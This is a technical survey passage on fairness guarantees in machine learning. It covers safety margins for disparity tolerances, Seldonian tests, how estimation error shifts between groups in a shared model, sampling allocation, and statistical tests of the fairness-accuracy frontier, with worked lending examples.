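The term λε is the loss from leaving part of the tolerance unused. Since λ is the slope of the frontier, aiming ε below the tolerance adds about λε to the error. In the two-group example, λ is 0.04 at a tolerance of 0.15. With 10,000 people per group, λε is 0.00046, which is nearly all of the added error. With 100 per group, λε is 0.0047 and the total added error is 0.0073. The rest arises because the frontier gets steeper toward parity.

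The term e^(γ+1) is the loss from misjudged scores, which also occurs in classification without a fairness constraint. The last term is the loss from misjudging how much each person contributes to the disparity. It includes λ because the rule multiplies φ by λ.

In the example with known scores, the loss from estimating the thresholds without a margin shrank as 1/n. The margin shrinks only as 1/√n, so 100 times as much data reduces its effect by a factor of 10 instead of 100. This makes little difference when the scores are hard to learn, because the loss from estimating them then shrinks even more slowly. But if a logistic regression model has the right form, the other losses shrink faster than the margin, which becomes the main source of loss from limited data.

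Hou and Zhang also prove lower bounds. Their lower bound for group-aware classifiers contains only the score term. They conjecture that a loss of about λ/√n is also unavoidable, but haven't proved it.

The upper bound excludes tolerances close to the unconstrained classifier's disparity, which is 0.25 in the example. At a tolerance of exactly 0.25, a developer with 100 people per group would still aim for a disparity of about 0.13, which adds 0.0027 to the error, but the formula gives an increase of zero because λ is zero.

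### Is unused tolerance a loss?

Hou and Zhang object that fairness-aware excess risk, the measure Zeng and colleagues use, is always smaller than ordinary excess risk and may understate how hard fair classification is. The formula supports this objection for classifiers that meet the tolerance α. If such a classifier has a disparity of α′, its fairness-aware excess risk is its ordinary excess risk minus λ(α − α′), so each unit of unused tolerance lowers the measure by λ.

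The credit reduces the loss from 0.0073 to 0.0027 in the example with 100 people per group, and from 0.0005 to 0.00003 with 10,000 per group. Fairness-aware excess risk therefore leaves out nearly all of the cost of a safety margin in large samples. When λ is above zero, it equals ordinary excess risk for a fair classifier only if the classifier uses the entire tolerance, although Zeng and colleagues describe the two as equal whenever a classifier is fair.

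"Always" goes too far, however, since fairness-aware excess risk is the larger of the two for classifiers that break the tolerance.

The appropriate measure depends on why the tolerance exists. A lender that must stay under a fixed limit gains nothing from being far below it, so ordinary excess risk among classifiers that meet the limit is the better measure. A lender that values every reduction in disparity at λ should count the credit for lower disparity, but it would have less reason to insist on a 95 percent guarantee.

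### When the classifier can't use group membership

Some developers have group membership in their historical data but are not allowed to use it in decisions. Hou and Zhang mention the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. A group-blind classifier has to use a person's features to estimate how the disparity would change if that person were accepted. If the features are weak predictors of group membership, φ is close to zero for everyone, and λ may have to be very large to change enough decisions.

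Group-aware classifiers don't have this problem. Under equal opportunity, the threshold for the favored group is 1/(2 − λ/q1), which reaches 1 when λ equals q1. The rule then rejects everyone in the favored group, so the gap can no longer be in that group's favor. The search must therefore stop at or before λ = q1, which is less than 1.

For a group-blind classifier, λ can reach about 1/α. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans. Half of all applicants are strong, with a score of 0.9, and half are weak, with a score of 0.1. Strong applicants make up 55 percent of group 1 and 45 percent of group 0. Accepting exactly the strong applicants gives an error of 0.10 and a demographic disparity of 0.10.

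A group-aware lender can halve the disparity by rejecting a few strong applicants from group 1 and accepting a few weak ones from group 0, which changes 2.5 percent of decisions. Each change adds 0.8 expected mistakes, so the error rises to 0.12. A group-blind lender can reduce the disparity only by treating strong and weak applicants more alike, for example by rejecting a random half of the strong ones. This changes 25 percent of decisions and raises the error to 0.30.

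| Strong applicants, group 1 / group 0 | Tolerance | Group-aware error | Group-aware λ | Group-blind error | Group-blind λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 0.05 | 0.120 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 4 |
| 51% / 49% | 0.01 | 0.104 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 20 |

In the second row, the groups are more alike and the lender again halves the disparity. The group-aware lender now has less to correct, but the group-blind lender still adds 0.20 to the error while reducing the disparity by only a fifth as much as in the first row. λ can't exceed 1/α, because rejecting everyone removes the whole disparity and adds at most 1 to the error.

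The figures in the table apply to a lender who knows the population. A large λ also increases the error that limited data adds. In the first row, a safety margin of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the group-blind error and 0.004 to the group-aware error.

If the tolerance is too small for the sample, the excess risk may be large. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02, and the group-blind lender doesn't know whether the shares of strong applicants are 52 and 48 percent or 51 and 49. Every group-blind classifier has twice the disparity in the first population as in the second. To stay within the tolerance, the lender has to reject half the strong applicants in the first population, with an error of 0.30, but can accept all of them in the second, with an error of 0.10.

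With 1,000 people from each group, the observed difference in shares has a standard deviation of 0.022, so the two populations are hard to tell apart. A lender who must meet the tolerance in the first population with 95 percent confidence can safely accept all strong applicants in only about a quarter of samples from the second. In the rest, the lender's error is 0.20 higher than necessary. Hou and Zhang use a similar pair of populations to prove that every group-blind method with a fairness guarantee has this problem. Once α falls below the order of 1/√n, the worst-case excess risk stays near a constant.

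Having to learn who belongs to which group makes this worse. If group membership depends on four features with smoothness β = 1, the worst-case excess risk is already constant when α is below about n^(−1/6), ignoring constant factors. This threshold is about 0.2 for 10,000 people and 0.1 for a million. These are worst cases, and λ is smaller when the features reveal more about the group. Hou and Zhang note that the result is surprising, because a stricter tolerance leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, which might seem to make the best one easier to find.

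### Simulations and census data

In Hou and Zhang's main simulation, 79 percent of the population belongs to the larger group, and only 12 percent belongs to the smaller group and has a positive label. They used 1,000 people for training, 1,000 for calibration and 5,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment 100 times. They compared their method with a plug-in rule from Zeng and colleagues' work on linear constraints and with MBS, which Chen, Klochkov and Liu published in 2024. Neither of these methods uses a safety margin. The table shows the results for a tolerance of 0.08 and a δ of 0.05.

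| | Average gap | 95th percentile of the gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind: Hou and Zhang | 0.043 | 0.091 | 0.312 |
| Group-blind: plug-in rule | 0.097 | 0.202 | 0.272 |
| Group-blind: MBS | 0.082 | 0.157 | 0.278 |
| Group-blind: optimum | – | – | 0.263 |
| Group-aware: Hou and Zhang | 0.035 | 0.078 | 0.183 |
| Group-aware: plug-in rule | 0.112 | 0.252 | 0.179 |
| Group-aware: optimum | – | – | 0.161 |

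MBS met the tolerance almost exactly on average, but one run in 20 had a gap of about twice the tolerance or more. The safety margin prevented most of these large gaps, but it also made the group-blind classifier's error three to four percentage points higher than that of the competing methods.

The comparison with MBS depends on the tolerance. With tolerances of 0.14 and 0.17, Hou and Zhang's group-blind classifier had 95th percentiles of 0.126 and 0.182 and errors of 0.286 and 0.267. The MBS result in the table lies almost on the line between these two points. The margin therefore mostly moves a classifier along the same trade-off, and a developer could add one to MBS too. The plug-in rule did worse because it measures the gap using its estimates of φ, and errors in those estimates make the measurement less reliable.

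Hou and Zhang also report that, as the tolerance tightens, excess risk grows sharply for group-blind classifiers and stays relatively stable for group-aware ones, but the difference is smaller than this description suggests. Between tolerances of 0.20 and 0.08, excess error rose from 0.036 to 0.049 for the group-blind classifier and from 0.015 to 0.022 for the group-aware one. The group-blind classifier's total error rose by 0.059, but 0.046 of that came from the rise in optimal error on the population frontier.

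The experiment on the Adult dataset used 16,000 people for training, 16,000 for calibration and 16,842 for testing. All the methods had errors of about 15 percent, so the guarantee added little error. But the measured gap exceeded the tolerance more often than δ permits, as these 95th percentiles show.

| Tolerance | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhang, group-blind | 0.059 | 0.077 | 0.109 | 0.120 |
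| Hou and Zhang, group-aware | 0.060 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| Plug-in rule, group-blind | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| MBS, group-blind | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.132 |

Part of the excess comes from the test data. Each test set included only about 600 high-earning women, so the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.02 even when the true gap is fixed. The rest comes from the margin the team used.

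### The margin in the theorem and the margin in the experiments

For equal opportunity, the theorem's margin is the sum over the two groups of

72√(2 ln(4e²)/n) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of people in the group with a positive label in the calibration data, and e here is the base of natural logarithms. With δ = 0.05 and equal groups, this comes to 378/√n. The tolerance must be at least twice the margin, so a tolerance of 0.10 would require about 57 million people with a positive label in each group.

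Hou and Zhang explain that they wanted to show that a margin exists which holds for every population and shrinks as 1/√n, not to find the smallest possible one. In the experiments they replaced it with √(ln(1/δ)/n), because the theorem's version may be too conservative in practice. Here, unlike in the theorem, n is apparently the number of people with a positive label across both groups.

The replacement margin is too small when one group has few positive labels. On Adult, it is about 0.028, based on about 3,800 high earners. But most of the sampling error comes from the roughly 600 women among them, so 95 percent confidence requires a margin of about 0.037. With a margin of 0.028, the true gap should exceed the tolerance in about 11 percent of runs instead of 5 percent. After adding the noise in the test data, the 95th percentile of the measured gap should be about 0.024 above the tolerance,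 close to what the team observed.

Another of their simulations had only 500 calibration points. The replacement margin was then about 0.10, which exceeded the strictest tolerance of 0.08, so the theorem's condition could not hold. The 95th percentile of the gap was 0.137 for the group-blind classifier and 0.121 for the group-aware one.

A margin smaller than the theorem's can still be rigorous. A group-aware rule accepts the people above some score in each group. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error at all such thresholds at once, which removes the term with the factor of 72. The sample needed for a tolerance of 0.10 then falls from 57 million people per group to about 3,500. On Adult, this margin would be about 0.09, three times the one used in the experiments. The guarantee is therefore practical for moderately large samples, but the experiments don't demonstrate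 it because they used a margin that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Calculating the failure probability exactly

*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022), an earlier group-aware method, avoids a general-purpose margin. It places each group's threshold at one of the scores in the sample. Suppose a group has n people with a positive label in the sample, and the threshold is the k-th lowest of their scores. Among everyone in the population who belongs to that group and has a positive label, the share scoring below the threshold then follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, whatever the distribution of scores. With k = 50 and n = 100, the standard deviation of that share is 0.05.

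The developer can therefore calculate the probability that a given pair of thresholds violates the tolerance. FaiREE discards the pairs for which this probability is above δ and chooses the remaining pair with the lowest estimated error.

At least one pair of thresholds qualifies if each group has ln(δ/2)/ln(1 − α) people with a positive label, rounded up. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this is 36 people. With only 36, however, both thresholds in the qualifying pair are at the highest score in the sample, so the classifier rejects nearly everyone. Thresholds that accept about half the people with a positive label require about 190 such people in each group.

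Choosing the best of many pairs after seeing the data raises the chance that the guarantee fails. Li and colleagues account for this in their main theorem by dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of candidate pairs. With 100 candidates, the minimum rises from 36 to 79, and the number needed for thresholds near the middle rises from about 190 to 600. This correction is probably stricter than necessary, because neighboring pairs tend to fail on the same samples.

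In a simulation with 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.08, the 95th percentile of the equal opportunity gap was 0.073 for FaiREE and 0.265 for FairBayes, which has no safety margin. FaiREE was 62 percent accurate and FairBayes 66 percent. On the Adult dataset, FaiREE's 95th percentiles were 0.065, 0.090 and 0.124 for tolerances of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of FairBayes's. When Li and colleagues required equalized odds at a tolerance of 0.07, accuracy fell to 51 percent, compared with about 76 percent for a classifier that rejects everyone.

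### Returning no classifier

A method can also decline to produce a classifier when the data are insufficient. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposes a framework for this, called Seldonian. The user defines a measure of undesirable behavior and a failure probability. The algorithm finds a candidate on one part of the data, tests it on another, and returns "No Solution Found" if the test doesn't give enough confidence that the candidate avoids this behavior.

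Thomas and colleagues used the idea to predict the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 percent.

With little data, such a test fails even good classifiers. In the two-group example, a developer with 100 test cases per group and a tolerance of 0.15 can accept a candidate only if its observed disparity is at most 0.034 in either direction. A classifier with no true disparity passes about 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 test cases per group, it almost always passes, and a classifier with a true disparity of 0.10 passes about 73 percent of the time. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) acknowledges that the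 tolerance, the failure probability and the dataset can all be so small that no useful algorithm can give the guarantee.

An algorithm that never returns a classifier satisfies the guarantee trivially. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore also requires that, if a useful fair classifier exists, the probability of returning a fair one approach 1 as the data grow. This requirement does not determine how often the algorithm succeeds with data from 200 people.

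The failure probability counts "No Solution Found" as fair. Suppose the training method always produces candidates with a true disparity of 0.16. With 100 test cases per group, about 3 percent of these candidates pass. The algorithm satisfies its 95 percent guarantee, yet every classifier it returns exceeds the tolerance. A developer who keeps collecting new samples until a candidate passes will eventually deploy one that exceeds the tolerance.

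Hou and Zhang's method and FaiREE adjust the thresholds instead of only testing a finished candidate, so they can often make an unfair model acceptable. They also work with a model that somebody else trained. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm, by contrast, can certify only the solutions it produces itself.

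## One model for two groups: how estimation error is shared

The methods described so far mostly limit differences in the groups' rates of positive decisions. A developer may care instead about which group is more affected by a model's mistakes. Fallah and colleagues study this for a single model that has to serve two groups. American lenders often have to use a single model, because the common reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out separate models for groups defined by race or sex.

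Their main results concern linear regression with squared loss. The model predicts a number, such as the share of a loan a borrower will repay, by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results. A group's error is its average squared prediction error, and fairness means the two groups' errors are equal. An extension to logistic regression connects the results to classifiers.

### The frontier of group-error pairs

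Every model produces a pair of errors, one for each group. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) count one pair as better than another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no wider, and at least one of the three is smaller. The frontier consists of the pairs that no available model can improve on in this way, and its shape depends on the features.

Features are balanced if each group has lower error than the other under the model that suits it best. Liang and colleagues give the example of a lender who knows how often borrowers change address. Frequent moves may be a good sign among high-income borrowers, who mostly move for new opportunities, and a bad sign among low-income borrowers, who mostly move because of evictions. A model that weights the feature correctly for one group weights it incorrectly for the other. When features are balanced, the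 frontier runs from one group's best model to the other's, and any move along it lowers one group's error and raises the other's.

Features are skewed if the same group has the lower error under both models. Suppose half of each group has a positive label and half has a "yes" on a yes-or-no feature, and the feature matches the label for 3/4 of group 1 and 2/3 of group 0. Predicting that the label matches the feature is best for both groups and gives errors of 25 and 33 percent. The only way to equalize the errors is to ignore the feature, which raises both to 50 percent. These equal errors are on the frontier because every rule with lower errors has a wider gap. Liang and colleagues prove that making predictions worse for both groups to narrow the gap can be justified only when the features are skewed.

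In the linear setting, each group has an ideal model, the one with the lowest error for that group. Any model's error in a group is the sum of

- the group's noise, which is the variance of outcomes around the ideal predictions
- the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the ideal ones.

The features are balanced if the groups are equally noisy. They are also balanced if one group is noisier, as long as applying that group's ideal model to the other group would raise the other group's error by at least the difference in noise.

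To pick a point on the frontier, the developer chooses a group weight w and minimizes

w × (error in group 1) + (1 − w) × (error in group 0).

With balanced features, varying the weight w from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier. Raising w lowers group 1's error. This narrows the gap between the two groups' errors until they are equal, then widens it in the other direction, so w does not itself measure fairness. With skewed features, no value of w reaches the part of the frontier where both errors rise.

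### A small total loss and a larger shift

The model that minimizes the weighted error in the population is a compromise between the two ideal models. A model trained on a sample will differ from it slightly. For each person, let u be the trained model's prediction minus the compromise prediction, and let v be the compromise prediction minus the ideal one for that person's group. The trained model is then u + v away from the ideal. Since (u + v)² exceeds v² by u² + 2uv, averaging over a group gives

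change in the group's error = average of u² + 2 × (average of uv).

In the weighted error, the uv terms cancel. If they didn't, a small step from the compromise in the direction of u, or in the opposite direction, would reduce the weighted error, but the compromise already has the lowest. This leaves

change in weighted error = w × (average of u² in group 1) + (1 − w) × (average of u² in group 0).

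The weighted error can therefore only rise, by an amount proportional to the square of the estimation error. Each group's own error also contains the uv term, which is proportional to the estimation error itself and can be positive or negative.

Suppose there is one feature, and its average square and the noise are both 1 in each group. The ideal coefficient is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0. With w = 1/2, the compromise is 0.5, and both groups have an error of 1.25. If training gives 0.6 instead, group 1's error falls to 1.16 and group 0's rises to 1.36. The average error rises by only 0.01, but the two groups' errors now differ by 0.20.

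The next table assumes that the feature is normally distributed and that the developer estimates each group's coefficient from its own sample and averages the two estimates.

| People per group | Average rise in weighted error | Standard deviation of the change in each group's error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |

With 100 people per group, the typical shift is 14 times the average loss, and with 10,000 it is about 140 times. A developer who monitors only the weighted error would miss nearly all of this shift. It matters most to a developer who has promised to keep the gap between the groups' errors below a limit, because one error rises as the other falls, so the gap changes by twice as much as either error.

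Fallah and colleagues prove that, when the features are uncorrelated and equally spread within each group, each group's chance of gaining from estimation error approaches one half as the samples grow. The two groups can't both gain, so in large samples one nearly always gains and the other loses. In small samples with many features, the squared term can outweigh the shift. With 15 such features, 30 people per group and ideal models one unit apart, the squared term averages 0.54 and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.19, so both groups would almost always lose.

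### When the distribution of features is known

A lender with few repayment records can still use unlabeled data to learn the distribution of features almost exactly, though the coefficients remain uncertain.

With one feature, the compromise coefficient is

(w·s1·b1 + (1 − w)·s0·b0) / (w·s1 + (1 − w)·s0),

where b1 and b0 are the groups' ideal coefficients and s1 and s0 are the average squares of the feature. The group with the larger feature values counts for more, because the same mistake in the coefficient changes its predictions more. If s0 were 4 instead of 1 in the example, equal weights on the groups' errors would give a compromise of 0.2 instead of 0.5. With many features, s1 and s0 become matrices that also record how the features vary together (Fallah and colleagues call them covariances).

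The best method is to fit an ordinary regression in each group and put the coefficients into this formula with the known s1 and s0. Fallah and colleagues prove that no other method has a lower worst-case expected loss with the same data. Averaging feature times outcome in each group's sample and dividing by the known average square does badly when coefficients are large, and has no finite worst-case loss. If the true coefficient is 100 and the feature's average square is 1.1 in the sample instead of 1, this method gives about 110, while ordinary regression divides by the sample's 1.1 and gets about 100.

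The best method's expected loss doesn't depend on how far apart the two ideal models are. A larger distance changes the compromise between them but doesn't make it harder to estimate.

However, the groups don't necessarily share the loss equally. One simulation uses 30 people per group, 15 normally distributed features, equal weights and noise of 1. The features have a standard deviation of 1 in group 1 and 2.5 in group 0. The exact formula for the best method gives an expected rise in error of 0.15 for group 1 and 0.92 for group 0. If the features had the same distribution in both groups, the expected losses would be equal even with unequal samples. Data from either group improves the shared coefficients, so it helps both groups.

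### When the features must be learned too

Without outside information, the developer must estimate s1 and s0 from the same small samples, which adds a second source of error. Even if the lender in the example knew that the ideal coefficients were 1 and 0, sample values of 1.2 for s1 and 0.9 for s0 would put the compromise at 0.57 instead of 0.50.

Fallah and colleagues use weighted least squares in this case, which minimizes the weighted error on the sample, and show that no method can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. For d uncorrelated normal features with an average square of 1, and noise of 1 in both groups, their decomposition gives an expected loss in large samples of approximately

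d × [w²/n1 + (1 − w)²/n0] + (d + 1) × w²(1 − w)² × D² × [1/n1 + 1/n0].

Here n1 and n0 are the sample sizes, and D is the distance between the ideal models, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their coefficients. The first part also occurs when the distribution of features is known. Fallah and colleagues call the second part bias, but unlike the bias in Chen and colleagues' decomposition, it shrinks as the samples grow. It disappears if the ideal models coincide or if w is 0 or 1, because no compromise between the groups is then needed.

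This error can also favor one group systematically. Suppose group 1's sample is so large that s1 is known to be 1, while s0 could be estimated as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If the ideal coefficient is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0, and the groups have equal weights, the compromise would be 0.67 or 0.40. The average is 0.53, which is closer to the ideal for group 1, the group with more data. If the ideal coefficients are 2 apart and group 0 has a sample of 100, the expected error rises by about 0.0175 in group 0 and falls by about 0.0025 in group 1, so group 1 benefits on average from the shortage of data on group 0. This can't happen with the best method for known features, because its estimates are correct on average.

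### Dividing a sampling budget

A developer who can afford 1,000 outcomes has to decide how many to collect from each group. With a known distribution of features, equal noise and equally spread features, the loss is proportional to w²/n1 + (1 − w)²/n0. One more person from group 1 reduces it by about w²/n1², and one more from group 0 by about (1 − w)²/n0². The best division makes these equal, so n1/n0 = w/(1 − w). Fallah and colleagues' general rule is

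n1/n0 = [w·σ1 / ((1 − w)·σ0)] × √(T1/T0),

where σ1 and σ0 are the standard deviations of the noise. T1 and T0 measure how widely each group's features are spread, and with one feature their ratio is s1/s0. The rule assumes that every person costs the same to sample. It has the same form as Neyman's 1934 rule for surveys, which samples each part of a population in proportion to its size times its standard deviation.

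With w = 0.9 and otherwise equal groups, the rule asks for 9 people from group 1 for every one from group 0, or 900 and 100. Splitting the budget equally would raise the expected loss by 64 percent. If the noise in group 0 has three times the standard deviation, the ratio falls to 3 to 1, or 750 and 250. (If only its variance is three times as large, the ratio is about 5 to 1.)

Extra data on the noisier group reduces estimation error but not the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, the noise terms are 9 and 1, and the features are balanced only if group 0's ideal model would add at least 8 to group 1's error. Otherwise, group 0 has the higher error for any weight and sample size.

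More equal sampling becomes better when the developer must also learn the distribution of features and the ideal models are far apart. The second part of the loss formula depends equally on 1/n1 and 1/n0, so equal samples minimize that part. The table applies the formula to w = 0.9 and 15 features.

| Distance between ideal models | Best ratio | People from group 1, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 to 1 | 900 |
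| 1 | 6.6 to 1 | 870 |
| 2 | 4.4 to 1 | 810 |
| 5 | 2.1 to 1 | 680 |
| 10 | 1.4 to 1 | 580 |

At a distance of 2, the two ideal predictions for the same person typically differ by twice the standard deviation of the noise. This is a large disagreement, but keeping the 900 to 100 split would raise the loss by only about 8 percent. At a distance of 10, keeping that split would more than double the loss. The simple rule is therefore adequate unless the groups differ greatly. A developer usually doesn't know the noise or the distance beforehand, and would have to estimate them from a pilot sample or compare learning curves for each group, as Chen and colleagues did.

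### Choosing the weight after seeing the results

Developers often want to fit models for many values of w before choosing one. This again calls for uniform convergence, and Fallah and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all weights at once. For each w, it covers the distance between the trained model's pair of population errors and the compromise model's pair. With m = d + ln(8/δ), the largest of these distances is at most

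C × [√(m/n1) + m/n1 + √(m/n0) + m/n0]

with probability at least 1 − δ, less a small allowance that shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. C depends on the noise, the distribution of features and the distance between the ideal models, but not on the sample sizes. The bound shrinks as the square root of the sample size because it includes the shift between the groups as well as the loss in weighted error.

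For 15 features and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 0.32 with 1,000 people from each group. It falls to 0.18 with 100,000 people from group 1 and still 1,000 from group 0, and more data on group 1 would never bring it below 0.16. At w = 0 the model uses only group 0's data, so the smaller sample limits the accuracy of the whole curve.

C is too complicated to use with real data, so the theorem gives a rate of improvement but no error bar. The theorem also concerns population errors, which the developer still has to estimate. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops statistical tests for the frontier itself.

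### Simulations

Fallah and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data with 15 normally distributed features and noise of 1. They fitted models for 50 weights, with 100 simulated samples for each weight.

In the earlier simulation, where group 0's features were more widely spread, estimation raised group 0's error more than group 1's on average. In a second simulation, the features had a standard deviation of 1.75 in both groups, and the samples were 50 and 30. The average rise in error was then about the same for both groups, even when the developer had to learn the distribution of features, so the pull toward the larger sample was weak in this setting.

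A test of the sampling rule held the total sample fixed and varied group 1's share. With a known distribution of features, the loss was lowest when about 71 percent of the sample came from group 1, compared with the 73 percent the rule predicted. With an unknown distribution, the best share moved from near w toward one half as the two groups' ideal models became more different.

They also calculated an "effective" weight for each trained model, which is the weight of the nearest point on the population frontier. It was lower than the intended weight when that was high and higher when it was low, so the trained models were closer to the middle of the frontier than the developer wanted. However, the effective weight can change even when no error is redistributed between the groups. In the one-feature example with w = 0.8, adding 0.1 to both groups' errors makes the point for w = 0.85 the nearest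 one.

All of these data came from linear models with normal noise, so the simulations check the theory under its own assumptions. They don't show how large the shifts are on real data.

### Logistic regression and other classifiers

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into an estimated probability of a positive label. Fallah and colleagues show that, for large samples and a fixed number of features, its expected loss has the same structure. One part comes from the randomness of labels and another from the distance between the ideal models. Each group's error also contains a term that cancels in the weighted total but need not average to zero over repeated samples, so it can consistently favor one group.

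The results for logistic regression are less precise because they describe only the leading terms. They also assume bounded features and a correct logistic model for each group. Fallah and colleagues do not prove that the method is optimal or derive a sampling rule for it.

These results measure a group's error by log loss, not by its share of wrong decisions. Log loss penalizes an estimated probability according to how unlikely it made the actual label. If a person's true probability is 0.51 and the model estimates 0.49, the expected log loss rises by only 0.0008, but a threshold of 1/2 now gives the opposite decision, which adds 0.02 to the expected number of mistakes. So two groups can have equal log loss and different rates of wrong decisions.

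The cancellation occurs for any smoothly varying error measure, as long as the target model is at a minimum and can be changed slightly in every direction. A group-blind classifier that minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' error rates can therefore shift mistakes between groups in the same way. Decision trees change in jumps, and training a neural network may not reach a minimum, so the argument applies to them only loosely. The formulas hold only when each group has several times as many people as features, so they don't cover models with more coefficients than training cases.

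A flexible model that can use group membership avoids much of the problem. Liang and colleagues show that when the features identify a person's group, one rule can give both groups their lowest possible error. In that case v is zero, so neither group can gain from estimation error. Any gap between those lowest errors comes from a difference in noise, the case that Chen and colleagues analyzed.

The sampling rule changes too. If each group effectively has its own linear model, with equal noise and equally many features, the weighted loss is proportional to w/n1 + (1 − w)/n0. For w = 0.9, the best ratio of group 1 to group 0 samples is then 3 to 1 rather than 9 to 1. Group 0 needs a larger share because data from group 1 no longer helps it. A flexible group-blind model falls in between. If the ideal predictions for the two groups differ, it still has to compromise for people whose features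 don't reveal their group.

Constraints on decision rates fit this framework least well. In the earlier two-group example of a population frontier, the unconstrained classifier gives the groups equal errors but different acceptance rates. Changing w would not equalize those rates, because each group already has its lowest possible error.

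## Statistical tests and confidence sets for the frontier

A regulator or court usually starts with an algorithm already in use and wants to know whether a better one exists. Under American law on disparate impact (harm that falls more heavily on one protected group), a policy that serves a legitimate business interest can still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest too. Checking for such an alternative requires testing whether the existing algorithm lies on the frontier, which itself has to be estimated from limited data. Liu and Molinari develop such tests for the frontier of group-error pairs in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*.

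### Describing the frontier with straight lines

Suppose a lender has one rating for each applicant, and the ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The chance of repaying is 0.02 + 0.8 × rating in group 1 and 0.18 + 0.8 × rating in group 0. The lender can't use group membership, so it applies the same cut-off to everyone.

| Cut-off | Error in group 1 | Error in group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
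| 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.300 | 0.064 |
| 0.4 | 0.324 | 0.292 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.032 |

The best cut-off is 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, and the frontier consists of the cut-offs in between. The lender currently uses 0.3, which is too lenient for both groups. Raising it to 0.4 would lower both groups' errors and halve the gap between them.

The feasible set contains every pair of group errors that some rule can produce. It is convex, because tossing a coin to choose between two rules gives the pair halfway between theirs. Its support function, which measures how far the set extends in each direction, therefore describes it completely. On a graph of the two errors, the function's value for a given direction is the position at which a straight line, moving toward the set from outside, first touches it. Together, the lines for all directions enclose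 exactly the feasible set.

The directions that matter most correspond to group weights. With weight w on group 1's error and 1 − w on group 0's, the line stops at the lowest achievable weighted error, which in this example is

0.292 + 0.032w(1 − w).

At w = 1/2 this value is 0.300, and the line touches the set at the cut-off of 0.5. For each applicant, the best rule makes the decision with the lower expected weighted loss, so we can calculate the value by averaging over applicants instead of searching through all possible rules.

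### Debiased estimation

The obvious estimate of that average is biased downward. For example, if applicants are equally likely to repay or default, any decision about them is wrong half the time. An estimate of their chance of repaying based on 100 similar people has a standard deviation of 0.05. The smaller of the estimated error rates for approving and rejecting them then averages 0.46 instead of 0.50, because sampling error usually pushes one rate below 0.50 and the other above it. This makes the frontier look better than it is and existing algorithms look worse by comparison.

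The 2024 version of Liu and Molinari's paper used a plug-in estimator of this kind and controlled the error by assuming very smooth relationships. The expected losses had to have at least 1.5 times as many derivatives as there were features, or 30 derivatives for 20 features. The 2025 revision uses debiased machine learning, which makes the final estimate insensitive to small errors in the models behind it. Typically, the analyst fits flexible models on one part of the data, uses them to choose decisions on another part, and scores those decisions against the actual outcomes. In the coin-toss case, the scored error averages 0.50, which is the correct value.

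As in linear regression, mistakes in the chosen decisions change the weighted error less than they change each group's own error. If the analyst uses a cut-off of 0.55 instead of 0.50, the average of the two groups' errors rises by 0.002, while group 1's error falls by 0.006 and group 0's rises by 0.010. The support function is therefore easier to estimate than the point where the line touches the set.

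Liu and Molinari prove that, in large samples, the errors in the estimated support function are jointly normal across all directions. For a single direction, this gives an ordinary confidence interval. In the example, the 95 percent interval for the equally weighted error of 0.300 would be about ±0.020 with 1,000 people per group and ±0.006 with 10,000. The joint distribution also gives the correlations between errors in different directions, which an analyst needs to test any hypothesis about the whole curve.

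### Three hypotheses about the frontier

Liang and colleagues studied a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs while somebody else designs it. They found that banning the use of group identity makes every point on the frontier worse if the remaining features are strictly balanced. Liu and Molinari test for this balance by multiplying the difference between the groups' errors under group 1's best rule by the same difference under group 0's best rule. A negative product means that the features are balanced and the ban is harmful. In the lender's case, the differences are −0.032 and 0.032, so the product is negative. If the lender could use group membership, it could give both groups an error of 0.292. A significantly negative product is evidence against a ban, but an insignificant one doesn't show that a ban is harmless.

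To test whether an algorithm is on the frontier, consider all pairs of errors that would be at least as good as the algorithm's own for both groups and for the gap. The algorithm is on the frontier exactly when a straight line can separate this region from the feasible set. For the lender's cut-off of 0.3, the current weighted error exceeds the lowest achievable one by

0.008 + 0.032w + 0.032w².

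This is at least 0.008 whatever the weight, so no weight justifies the current rule. For a cut-off of 0.4, the excess is 0.032w², which is zero when all the weight is on group 0, so that rule is on the frontier. (The full test also includes directions with a negative weight on one group's error. They cover rules that only a preference for a narrower gap could justify.)

With real data, even an algorithm on the frontier will usually show some excess, so the test checks whether the smallest excess is larger than chance would explain. The smallest excess is a minimum over directions, which makes its distribution non-normal, so Liu and Molinari derive its critical values from the joint distribution of the support function.

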